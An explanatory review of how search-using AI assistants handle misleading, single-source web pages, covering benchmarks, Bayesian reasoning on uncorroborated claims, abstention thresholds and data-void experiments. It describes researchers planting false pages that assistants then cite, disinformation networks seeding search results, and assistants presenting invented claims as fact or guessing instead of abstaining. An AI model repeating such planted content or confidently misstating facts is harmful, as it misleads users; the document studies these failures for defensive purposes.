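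Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with access to search had all checked it and judged it misleading. Three of the five were the models inside the open-source agents. These models rejected the documents when asked to check them but often relied on them when asked to write a report. Adoption reached 85.5% when the documents arrived just before the final writing stage, compared with 40.5% when they were there from the beginning, probably because later research could displace the early ones.

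### Misleading passages from Reddit

*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses real Reddit discussions, whereas the false pages in these benchmarks were all written for testing. Its dataset, RAGuard, has 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that PolitiFact had rated true or false, and 16,331 Reddit passages found by searching for those claims. Eight models judged the claims with and without passages, under a prompt warning that the passages might be irrelevant or wrong. The table gives the accuracy of four of them.

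| Model | No passages | Best match | Five best matches | Misleading passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

The last column is less alarming than it looks because it is partly circular. Zeng and colleagues labelled a passage misleading if GPT-4 misjudged the claim when given only that passage, and a passage that misled one model will tend to mislead others.

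The middle columns are better evidence because the system there retrieved the passages closest to the claim. With five passages, all eight models did worse than they did without retrieval, by between 0.5 and 12.2 points. Many of the passages didn't help, since only 36% of the claims had even one that led GPT-4 to the right verdict. The models may well have also read about famous politicians' claims in training, which would make them unusually accurate without retrieval. A model knows less about an obscure question, so searching puts less of its accuracy at risk, but it is also less able to reject a misleading post.

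In a small comparison on 64 claims, two people with only basic knowledge of politics became more accurate when they could read the passages, and two experts did well with or without them. One passage that misled a model described conditions at the start of the Covid pandemic, while the claim was about 2010. Human readers noticed the difference in dates.

### Instructions and developers' rules

Prompts can make a model check more, but the results are uneven. On *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify the evidence raised GPT-5.4's score when the false document was present from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two prompts that distinguished summaries from the underlying records raised it to 64 and 67, but the researchers wrote those prompts knowing what kind of false document to expect. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, without a defence, DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 60–76% of reports, depending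 on the model. A verification prompt cut this to 37–57%, and a second agent that checked the finished report cut it to 20–58%. Using both worked best for two of the models, but for the third it was worse than using either alone.

Developers also publish general rules for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec gives web pages and other tool outputs no authority by default, so a model should treat instructions in them as information, not obey them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar rule for documents and search results. It also covers which sources Claude should believe. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites.

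A rule against following instructions in web pages helps when a page contains hidden commands to the model. It doesn't help with the glue post, which contains bad advice but no commands to the model. Anthropic's guidance to be sceptical does apply to such a post, but Claude still has to work out that the source is unreliable.

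## What a single source can support, and when to decline to answer

When a question is rare, an assistant may find only one source and have nothing to compare it with. If it finds only one forum post about the valve on an old boiler, for example, it must decide how much to believe the post and whether to answer.

### Two kinds of rarity

Many sources on the open web have made few claims that anyone can check, and some questions have few sources that answer them.

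An assistant can manage when a source is unknown or when it is the only one on a topic, but a source that is both is hard to judge. If an unknown account answers a common question, the assistant can compare its answer with others. If a respected repair manual is the only source on an obscure valve, its record on other valves can partly stand in for corroboration. Neither check is available when the only description of the valve comes from an unknown account.

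Truth discovery can't help when one source gives one answer, because there is no agreement between sources to learn from. In this case, the TruthFinder formula set out in *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) just returns the site's starting trustworthiness. Leaving aside the formula's later adjustments, a site with trustworthiness t gives its only claim a confidence of 1 − (1 − t) = t. The site's new trustworthiness is the average confidence of its claims, which is t again, so a site that starts at 0.9 stays at 0.9.

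More answers from the same source don't help estimate its reliability if nobody else answers those questions. Suppose an account answers 100 yes/no questions, and the correct answer is "yes" about half the time. The account will say "yes" about half the time whether it is always right or only guessing. The estimate therefore depends on the priors for the source and the claim.

### The probability of an uncorroborated claim

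Take a yes/no question, and let r be the probability that the source gives the right answer, whichever answer that is. Let π be the prior for the claim. If the claim is true, the source makes it with probability r, and if it is false, with probability 1 − r. By Bayes' rule,

P(claim is true, given that the source makes it) = πr / (πr + (1 − π)(1 − r))

With r = 0.8 and an even prior, the probability that a claim is true given that the source asserts it is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80. For a surprising claim with a prior of 0.05, it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19) = 0.17. Of 100 such claims, five would be true and 95 false. The source would assert four of the true ones and 19 of the false ones, so only four of its 23 assertions would be right. A reliability of 0.8 is an average over all the questions a source answers, and its most surprising assertions are right much less often.

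| Source | Reliability | Result with an even prior | Result with a prior of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum account with no record | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Source in the example | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Forum account with thirty right answers | 0.925 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Very reliable source | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The two forum accounts have the scores the beta formula gave them earlier. Even thirty right answers out of thirty do not make the surprising claim more likely to be true than false.

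A low prior does not always count against a claim. Suppose a boiler has eleven equally likely pressure settings, so each has a prior of about 0.09. If a source of reliability 0.8 errs at random among the ten wrong settings, the setting it names still has a probability of 0.80, because a random error would seldom produce that particular setting. A low prior does count against claims that people often make even when the claims are false, such as popular misconceptions and jokes.

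The prior for the claim usually has to come from the model's own knowledge, which is weakest on rare subjects. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that after pretraining, a model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. General knowledge is enough to make glue on pizza implausible, but it helps little in judging which way to turn an unfamiliar valve.

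### What the silence of other sources adds

The absence of other reports is also evidence. Suppose the chance that no other source reports the claim is 20% if the claim is true and 90% if it is false. Finding no other report then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. In the even-prior example, the odds fall from 4 to 0.89 and the probability from 0.80 to 0.47. The probability of the surprising claim falls from 0.17 to 0.04.

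Textbooks often treat this "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, defend some versions as legitimate probabilistic reasoning and describe the textbook examples as weak rather than unsound. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, give a Bayesian justification for the claim that, under certain conditions, the absence of an argument for a hypothesis is an argument against it.

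In everyday life, people sometimes reject a claim because they think they would have heard about it if it were true. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg discusses this reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). He considers it reliable if somebody is in a position to report the fact, would do so reliably, has had enough time, and would reach the person doing the reasoning. *Knowing from not knowing* extends his account. A columnist in the Illinois Times gives the example of a sports fan who has heard nothing about a star player leaving and can reasonably conclude that the player is still there. But the columnist's friend used the same reasoning to deny that extreme poverty had fallen over two decades, and he was wrong because the fall had attracted little news coverage.

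Local, private and very recent facts fail one or more of these conditions. In the next table, the probabilities of silence are invented, and every claim has a prior probability of 0.5 and comes from a source with reliability 0.8.

| Claim | Silence if true | Silence if false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national product recall last month | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| The example above | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
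| A road accident twenty minutes ago | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| A village shop's opening hours | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| What one customer paid for a repair | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

A poor search also weakens the evidence from silence. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cautions that failing to retrieve a supporting paper does not establish that none exists. If the assistant's search misses the other reports half the time, the chance of finding none in the main example rises to 0.60 for a true claim and 0.95 for a false one. The probability that the claim is true is then 0.72 instead of 0.47.

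People may also stay silent for reasons of their own. Madsen and Yousefi model silence with a network of probabilities and suggest that it often reflects a conflict between a source's motives. We learn less when a manufacturer has not confirmed a fault in its own valve than when an independent tester has looked for the fault and reported nothing.

A lack of other reports can make a claim less likely without contradicting it. The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) separates these cases with three verdicts: supported, refuted and insufficient. The judge may choose "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement that contradicts the claim. Without this rule, a careless judge would mark claims as wrong because the evidence doesn't mention them. An assistant that follows the rule can still tell the user when nobody else reports a claim that others would probably have reported.

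### Who writes about an invented term

People choose what to write about, so those who write about a rare subject may be unlike a site's usual authors. If someone invents a medical syndrome, doctors who have never heard of it will not publish pages denying that it exists. A search for its name can find only pages that use the name, and the inventor may have written all of them. The question about eating rocks was similar.

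A site's average reliability can therefore be badly misleading. For example, a forum might have 1,000 posts, of which 800 are true. Of the 1,000, 980 are about subjects that people also discuss elsewhere, and 796 of those are true. The other 20 explain terms that appear nowhere else, and only four of them are true. The forum's average reliability is 0.80, but the right figure for a query about one of those terms is 0.20. That figure already accounts for the term's absence from other sites, so also multiplying the odds by 0.22 would count the same evidence twice.

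A claim that appears in only one source can still be reliable, but the assistant needs a plausible reason why that source would know and others would not. A boiler manufacturer, for example, may publish the only explanation of an error code because it designed the code, which makes its manual the best possible source. An unknown account that describes a new syndrome gives no such reason.

### The answering threshold

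Whether a probability of 0.47 or 0.80 is good enough depends on the cost of a mistake. Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong answer cost c, and abstention be worth 0. If the answer is right with probability p, giving it has an expected value of

p − c(1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is above zero when p is greater than c/(1 + c), so the assistant should answer above that threshold. The threshold is 0.5 for c = 1, 0.8 for c = 4, and 0.9 for c = 9. With c = 0, any guess is at least as good as abstaining.

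With c = 4, the source of reliability 0.8 is exactly on the threshold before the assistant considers silence. Once silence has reduced the probability to 0.47, answering has an expected value of −1.65. A higher c suits questions where a wrong answer could hurt the user. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a made-up expansion of an acronym is less harmful than a made-up limit on an elevator's capacity. They note that OpenAI's published rules rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but do not give numbers. An assistant must usually guess c from the question.

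### Abstaining, flagging, attributing and searching further

Besides answering plainly or declining, an assistant can flag a claim by giving it with a warning that the support is thin. Suppose a flagged answer scores 0.7 when right, because the user has to spend time checking it, and −0.7 when wrong, because the user usually catches the error. A plain wrong answer still scores −4.

| Probability that the claim is true | Plain answer | Flagged answer | Abstention |
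|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.47 | −1.65 | −0.04 | 0 |

With these values, abstaining is best below 0.5, flagging is best from 0.5 to about 0.92, and a plain answer is best above that. Most claims from a single decent source fall in the middle range. But if a user ignores the warning, a flagged answer has the same value as a plain one.

Attribution names the source of a claim, as in "according to a forum user, the valve turns clockwise". This sentence is true if the user wrote that, even if the valve turns the other way. Attribution works well for opinions and personal reports, because readers need to know whose they are. On a factual question, it leaves readers to judge a source they may know nothing about, and an official-sounding name can make a weak claim seem more credible.

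Attribution is therefore different from flagging, though a sentence can do both. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) classifies a citation as "flagged" if any caveat about the source or the claim accompanies it, and as "clear" if the assistant cites the source positively without a caveat. By this test, a bare "according to" would count as clear. One of the paper's flagged examples attributes a claim to a blog and adds "though I could not find corroborating sources". The reader learns where the claim came from and that the assistant looked for support and found none.

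The assistant can also search again before it decides. For the source of reliability 0.8, with an even prior and c = 4, a further search might find an independent report 80% of the time if the claim is true and 10% if it is false, as in the silence example. The search then succeeds 66% of the time and raises the probability that the claim is true to 0.97, which justifies a plain answer. If it fails, the probability falls to 0.47 and the assistant abstains. Searching raises the expected value from 0 to 0.56, so it is worthwhile unless its drawbacks outweigh that gain.

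This gain depends on the assistant treating a failed search as evidence and on the new page being independent. An assistant also needs a rule for when to stop searching. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some real questions are unanswerable however good the search. The system in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) searches up to a set number of times, then abstains if key parts of the question still lack support and the latest evidence is mostly unhelpful.

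### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers choose and tune models partly by their benchmark scores. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This scoring is the answering rule with c = 0. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Search does not remove the incentive, since a model that finds no conclusive evidence still scores better on average if it guesses.

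The 2026 paper illustrates the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column applies a penalty of 4 to the published percentages.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average score with c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −2.87 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.67 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When wrong answers are penalized, GPT-5-mini scores far higher, but a model that never answered would score 0 and beat both.

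Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust. When they told GPT-5-mini in the prompt that abstaining earned nothing, its share of unanswered questions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, so how often it abstained depended partly on instructions. Other models adjusted too little. With penalties of 3 and 9, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all had average scores below zero, even though they were given the scoring rule.

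Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. With a stated penalty of 1, this simple consistency check improved all four models' scores, raising GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. On ordinary accuracy, where the prompt did not mention scoring, it lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, which would discourage a developer from adopting it. The check would probably do little for an assistant whose only source is a false page, because both answers would repeat the page's claim.

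### How well models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, false premises and missing details. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and training models to reason step by step made abstention worse by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent, to some extent, whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't, which may explain the result.

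Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" Allowing up to ten Wikipedia searches per question raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the reported average for correct abstention on the unanswerable half from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3 3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight lost about 2.5 points on average.

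As o4-mini's search limit rose from zero to 19, its accuracy peaked at about seven, but it kept getting worse at abstaining. Models abstained more often when the search results contained negative evidence, meaning text that indicates the question has no answer. There may be no such text about an obscure false claim, because nobody has bothered to refute it.

Systems seem to abstain much better when they search closed collections of trusted documents. *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* reports that its 2026 system, prompted to use only the retrieved evidence, declined all 12 questions that its collection could not answer. Twelve questions is a small test, and the researchers warn that search methods that retrieve loosely related passages weaken the signal to abstain.

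Training can also help models decline to answer when they lack evidence. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) traces unsupported answers to training that rewards answers and never specifies what a model should do without evidence. The researchers trained models on matched versions of each question, with supporting, conflicting or no evidence. The models learned to abstain when the search had not found the relevant evidence, with no measurable loss of accuracy on questions with supporting evidence. Judging whether partly relevant evidence is sufficient remains an open problem.

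These methods test whether the retrieved text supports an answer, but an unreliable page can also support one. *MuninAI* (2026), a system for research groups, requires its reading model to quote a supporting sentence or abstain. This is a good defence against invented answers, but the glue post would pass because it contains a sentence recommending glue. *MuninAI* also describes RefusalBench, a test that introduces six kinds of flaw into passages, such as ambiguity, contradiction and speculation. None concerns who wrote the passage. An assistant's abstention rate when evidence is missing may therefore overstate how often it would decline to repeat a clear statement from a bad source.

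### The cost of constant hedging

Warnings are useless when they are indiscriminate. If an assistant attaches the same caveat to every answer, the caveat gives users no information about which answers are wrong, and they will learn to ignore it.

Models' unprompted hedges are not much better. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with a key detail missing. Removing the detail cut coverage, the share of questions a model attempts, from 98.3% to 66.3%, and raised selective risk, the share of attempted answers that are wrong, from 39.1% to 52.0%. But 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. Neither group comes close to the 0.8 threshold for c = 4. The questions came without retrieved pages, so hedging about web sources could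 differ.

The answering rule requires fewer warnings than this objection implies. If 50 of an assistant's 1,000 answers depend on one weak source, it can flag those 50 and give the well-corroborated ones without a warning. It can also adjust the threshold to the stakes, so that it guesses at a quiz question but warns the user or declines to answer when asked about a gas valve. A specific warning, such as "the only source I found is an unsigned forum post from 2014", also gives the user something to check.

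Some users will ignore even a specific warning. Under the payoffs used earlier, flagging a claim with a probability of 0.7 is worth 0.28 if the user heeds the warning and −0.50 if not. Flagging is therefore better on average than abstaining only if at least 64% of users heed the warning. Kalai and colleagues similarly think it may be better to withhold answers in which a model has little confidence, particularly from users who disregard such warnings.

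## What assistants do when a rare query has one unreliable source

A search for an obscure term may find almost nothing. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the name "data void" for this situation in May 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to search terms for which the relevant data is limited, missing or "deeply problematic".

Most data voids do little harm because hardly anyone searches for them. They can become more harmful when a news event or an unfamiliar phrase leads many people to search for the same term at once. In the 2019 edition of *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd describe five kinds that manipulators can exploit. The examples in the table are from *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*.

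| Kind | Why good pages are scarce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Reporters have not caught up with the event | False claims about who carried out the 2017 Sutherland Springs shooting, published before official information |
| Strategic new terms | The people who coined the term wrote the first pages about it | "Crisis actors", a phrase that conspiracy theorists spread after mass shootings |
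| Outdated terms | Writers have dropped the term, but people still search for it | "Social justice", which its opponents now write about more than its supporters |
| Fragmented concepts | Different wordings for one subject lead to separate sets of pages | "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" in 2018 |
| Problematic queries | Reputable writers seldom address the loaded wording | "Did the Holocaust happen?" |

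A question about the valve on an old boiler fits none of these kinds, because nobody coined the term or set out to mislead. The data void exists without a manipulator because few people ever wrote about the valve.

On an ordinary search results page, a reader can see that there are few results and that they come from blogs and fringe forums. An assistant's answer can hide this because it reads just as smoothly whether it draws on one page or fifty.

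### An experiment with 56 invented topics

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues created data voids of all five kinds and published a single page on each. They drafted 90 harmless false claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, and kept 56 after checking them. One was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red. Another defined "algorithmic sanctuary zones" as places where sensors and automated decisions are switched off.

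Before publishing anything, the researchers asked ChatGPT about 23 of the topics. It denied that 17 of them existed and related the other six to existing ideas, adding unsupported claims in three cases. So ChatGPT usually rejected an invented topic when a search found nothing about it.

The researchers collected their results 25 days after the pages went online. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each of the 56 topics in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 responses.

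| What the response did with the page | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited it: gave its content with a link | 144 | 28.6% |
| Used it: gave its content without a link | 5 | 1.0% |
| Listed it: gave a link but none of its content | 7 | 1.4% |
| None of these | 348 | 69.0% |

The page appeared in some form in 31.0% of responses. The strongest influence was the site's visibility, meaning how established it was and how easily search engines could find it.

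| Site visibility | Topics | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| Medium | 21 | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| Low | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the low-visibility sites, the overall figure rises to 42.3%. The searches may never have found the pages in the bottom row, so the zeros there are not evidence that the models recognized those pages as unreliable.

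Guerra and colleagues found no significant difference between the three assistants overall. But their statistical model assumes that visibility affects every assistant in the same way, and the raw figures suggest otherwise. Gemini's rate fell from 78% to 14% between high and medium visibility, while ChatGPT's rose slightly. The two groups of sites covered different topics, but each assistant answered the same questions, so topic alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Which assistant is safer may depend on how visible the site with the false page is.

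How often the page appeared also varied with the kind of data void, from 49% of responses about breaking news to 33% for new terms, 29% for outdated terms, 27% for fragmented concepts and 19% for problematic queries. After adjusting for visibility and the other factors, only breaking news and problematic queries clearly differed from the average, with odds of the page appearing 3.6 and 0.29 times the average, respectively. The researchers suggest that assistants may favour recent pages tied to a real event, and that conspiratorial wording may trigger safeguards, but they did not test either explanation.

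Much of the variation was between topics. A page about green jackets at an AI summit appeared in all nine responses on its topic, while eight of the 41 pages on more visible sites never appeared. Because responses on the same topic tend to be similar, the 504 responses contain much less information than responses on 504 separate topics would.

### Sceptical questions and missing warnings

Of the 149 responses that cited or used a planted page, 40 (26.8%) had a caveat near the citation. The next table combines these caveats with how often the page appeared. Its last column gives the share of all responses that cited or used the page without a caveat.

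| Tone of the question | Page appeared | Warning, if cited or used | Cited or used with no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.0% | 16.0% | 25.0% |
| Excited | 33.9% | 25.5% | 24.4% |
| Sceptical | 28.0% | 40.9% | 15.5% |
| All | 31.0% | 26.8% | 21.6% |

Sceptical wording barely changed how often the page appeared. The experiment was large enough to rule out a twofold change in the odds, but not a smaller one. Responses to sceptical questions included warnings more often than responses to plain questions, which reduced the share of responses without a warning from 25.0% to 15.5%.

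Gemini attached a warning to 18% of responses that cited or used a page, compared with 31% for Sonar Pro and 33% for ChatGPT. Warnings were more common than average for breaking news and less common for outdated terms. An old term's real history may make a false modern use of it look less suspicious.

Guerra and colleagues also tried neutral questions that included two phrases from the planted page, and the page appeared in 38.7% of responses instead of 31.0%. Someone who learned a claim's vocabulary from the person promoting it may therefore ask a question that leads back to that person's page.

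### Appearing in an answer and being endorsed

The 31% figure counts a response even if it linked to the page only to doubt it, or listed the page without using its content, so it does not measure how often the assistants accepted the false claim. The 21.6% of responses that cited or used the page without a caveat is a better estimate of how often an assistant presented it as an ordinary source.

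Even that figure is imperfect, because the researchers did not grade whether each answer was true as a whole. Some of the planted pages gave something real a new name. For example, an assistant could cite the page on "dual-proof login" and correctly explain that it means logging in with two verification steps. The invented details would be false, but the user would not be badly misled about how the login works.

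An answer can also mislead even when it includes a warning. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in France illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, and it repeated this at the end.

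NPR therefore counted a response as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the beginning, analysed the premise or the sourcing accurately in the body and reached the right conclusion. A correct warning at the end of a long false answer was not enough. Responses that met only some of the conditions counted as "muddled", which NPR treated as a kind of failure.

### Deliberate flooding or missing information

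The invented topics show what can happen when a search finds a false page, but not why assistants cite false pages in ordinary use. Researchers have disagreed about why assistants cite the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites. One theory is that its operators are "grooming" language models by flooding the web with false stories so that they end up in training data or search results. The other is that assistants cite Pravda sites mainly when a question falls into a data void, where there is little else to cite.

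Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested the two theories on ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to each chatbot from Manchester and from Bern, four times in each place, for a total of 416 responses. The questions were of three types:

- Five came from an audit by NewsGuard, the company that rates news sites.
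- Five closely matched very specific stories on Pravda sites, with details too obscure for anyone to have debunked them.
- Three concerned broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked.

Only 21 responses (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support disinformation. About two-thirds of the other 30 warned that the claims were unverified or linked them to known disinformation campaigns. The rest presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more standing than it deserves.

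All 34 citations of Pravda sites came from the specific questions, 20 from those modelled on Pravda stories and 14 from NewsGuard's. The three broad questions produced none in 96 responses, but would have produced about ten at the same rate. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite these sites because of information gaps, since successful grooming should have affected every type of question.

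The pattern fits the data-void theory, but it is weaker evidence against flooding. A debunked claim has many good pages about it, which could push Pravda sites out of the results however many articles the network had published. Flooding would work best where no other pages compete. The researchers reply that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and does not seem to target obscure topics. This tells us more about the operators' intentions than about the effect, because a network that publishes about everything will fill some data voids by accident. The evidence is also limited because the 96 responses to broad questions came from only three questions.

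NewsGuard's March 2025 report gave a much more alarming figure. According to Alyukov and colleagues, it found that chatbots repeated Pravda claims in 33% of answers. They criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its coding rules, for relying on obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim even though they identified it as disinformation.

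The mix of questions cannot explain the whole gap between 5% and 33%. Even if all 21 supporting responses had come from NewsGuard's five questions, they would have made up only 13% of the 160 responses to those questions. The rest must come from other prompts, the chatbots tested, the dates or the coding.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In its report for June, NewsGuard (2025) blamed chatbots' errors partly on reliable information being "scarce or delayed" during breaking news, which is close to describing a data void.

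### From declining to answering

An assistant that finds only a doubtful page can decline to answer, but NewsGuard's audits suggest that chatbots now seldom do. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news in August 2024 and again in August 2025. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the change between the two audits to the introduction of live web search.

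| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

The share of false answers rose from 18% to 35%, but the share of debunks, the remainder after the other two rows, also rose. Of the 31 percentage points that had been refusals, 17 in effect became false answers and 14 became correct ones. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose less steeply, from 26% to 35%.

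Whether this was an improvement depends on how heavily false answers are penalized. Under the earlier scoring rule, where a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, the average score went from 0.51 − 0.18c to 0.65 − 0.35c. The 2025 chatbots score higher only if c is below about 0.8. At c = 4, they score −0.75, compared with −0.21 for the chatbots from a year earlier.

These percentages vary from month to month. In June 2025, 40% of responses either repeated a false claim or declined to answer. In NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the figure was 25%, with 20% false claims and 5% refusals. Rates also vary by chatbot. The Decoder reported false claim rates for August 2025 ranging from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's model. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026. That audit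 used only ten false claims, so a few unusually easy or difficult ones could account for much of the change since August.

NPR's July 2026 test with NewsGuard had more encouraging results. It used a neutral question and a leading question about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. On average, six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They also had a lower rate of failing to challenge the stories than ordinary search, which NPR counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed on most of the stories for which they appeared.

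A Google spokesperson objected that such queries are "rare" and do not represent normal use. The objection is fair about how many people see these errors, but the test is just as relevant to rare queries. Most of these stories were also easier than a true one-source question, because fact-checkers had already investigated them. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools present inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

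An assistant may also find evidence that its user would have missed. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, described cases where the only page debunking a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and the chatbot found it and summarized it in English. Someone searching only in English would have encountered a data void.

### A hot-dog contest and an imaginary disease

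In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. He told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. The query was very rare, and Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that Google's search-trend data for the topic was a flat line.

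Germain had also invented some traffic officers who were famous for hula-hooping. During the interview, the presenter searched for them on Google, and the AI Overview described two of them and their achievements. The presenter's search is a useful independent check on Germain's account.

A reporter at Business Insider then published a rival article that ranked her first, but the assistant she tested still named Germain. He suspects that his own BBC article helped him, because it repeated the ranking while explaining that it was false, and other blogs had repeated it too. If he is right, reports debunking the claim strengthened it. Her attempt also differed from his because the topic was no longer a data void.

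The disease "bixonimania" is a less straightforward case. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented it to show her students how information enters language models. It supposedly discolours the eyelids of people who look at screens too much. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) in early 2024.

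The preprints on bixonimania were full of jokes. Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", that the methods section states that the whole paper is made up, and that the funders include the Sideshow Bob Foundation. Chatbots nevertheless presented the condition as real. When she described the symptoms, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other explanations and mentioned blue light.

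This is poor evidence of what assistants do with a single retrieved page, for three reasons. There were four texts, although all had the same origin. A peer-reviewed paper later cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which gave the disease an apparently independent source. Osmanovic Thunström also designed the project around training data, so a chatbot could have learned the name in training rather than from a search.

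Even an explicit admission in the paper does not help if the assistant retrieves only a different chunk. The preprint server's notice on *Bixonimania* (2024), a paper credited to the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, is a clearer signal. According to the notice, the paper went online on 6 May 2024, and the server withdrew it for fabricated content nearly two years later, on 10 April 2026.

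### Google's warning banners

A search engine can warn users about a data void before they read the results. Google has used three banners for this purpose. One appears when no result matches the query well, another when results are changing quickly, and a third when Google lacks confidence in the overall quality of the results. The third is the most relevant to a rare query with an unreliable source.

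Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, ran 1.4 million queries in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. They took the queries from social media posts that urged people to search for something. About 1% of the queries produced a banner, nearly always the one for poor matches. The low-quality banner appeared for 301 queries in the first round (about one in 4,700), about 220 in the second and none in the third.

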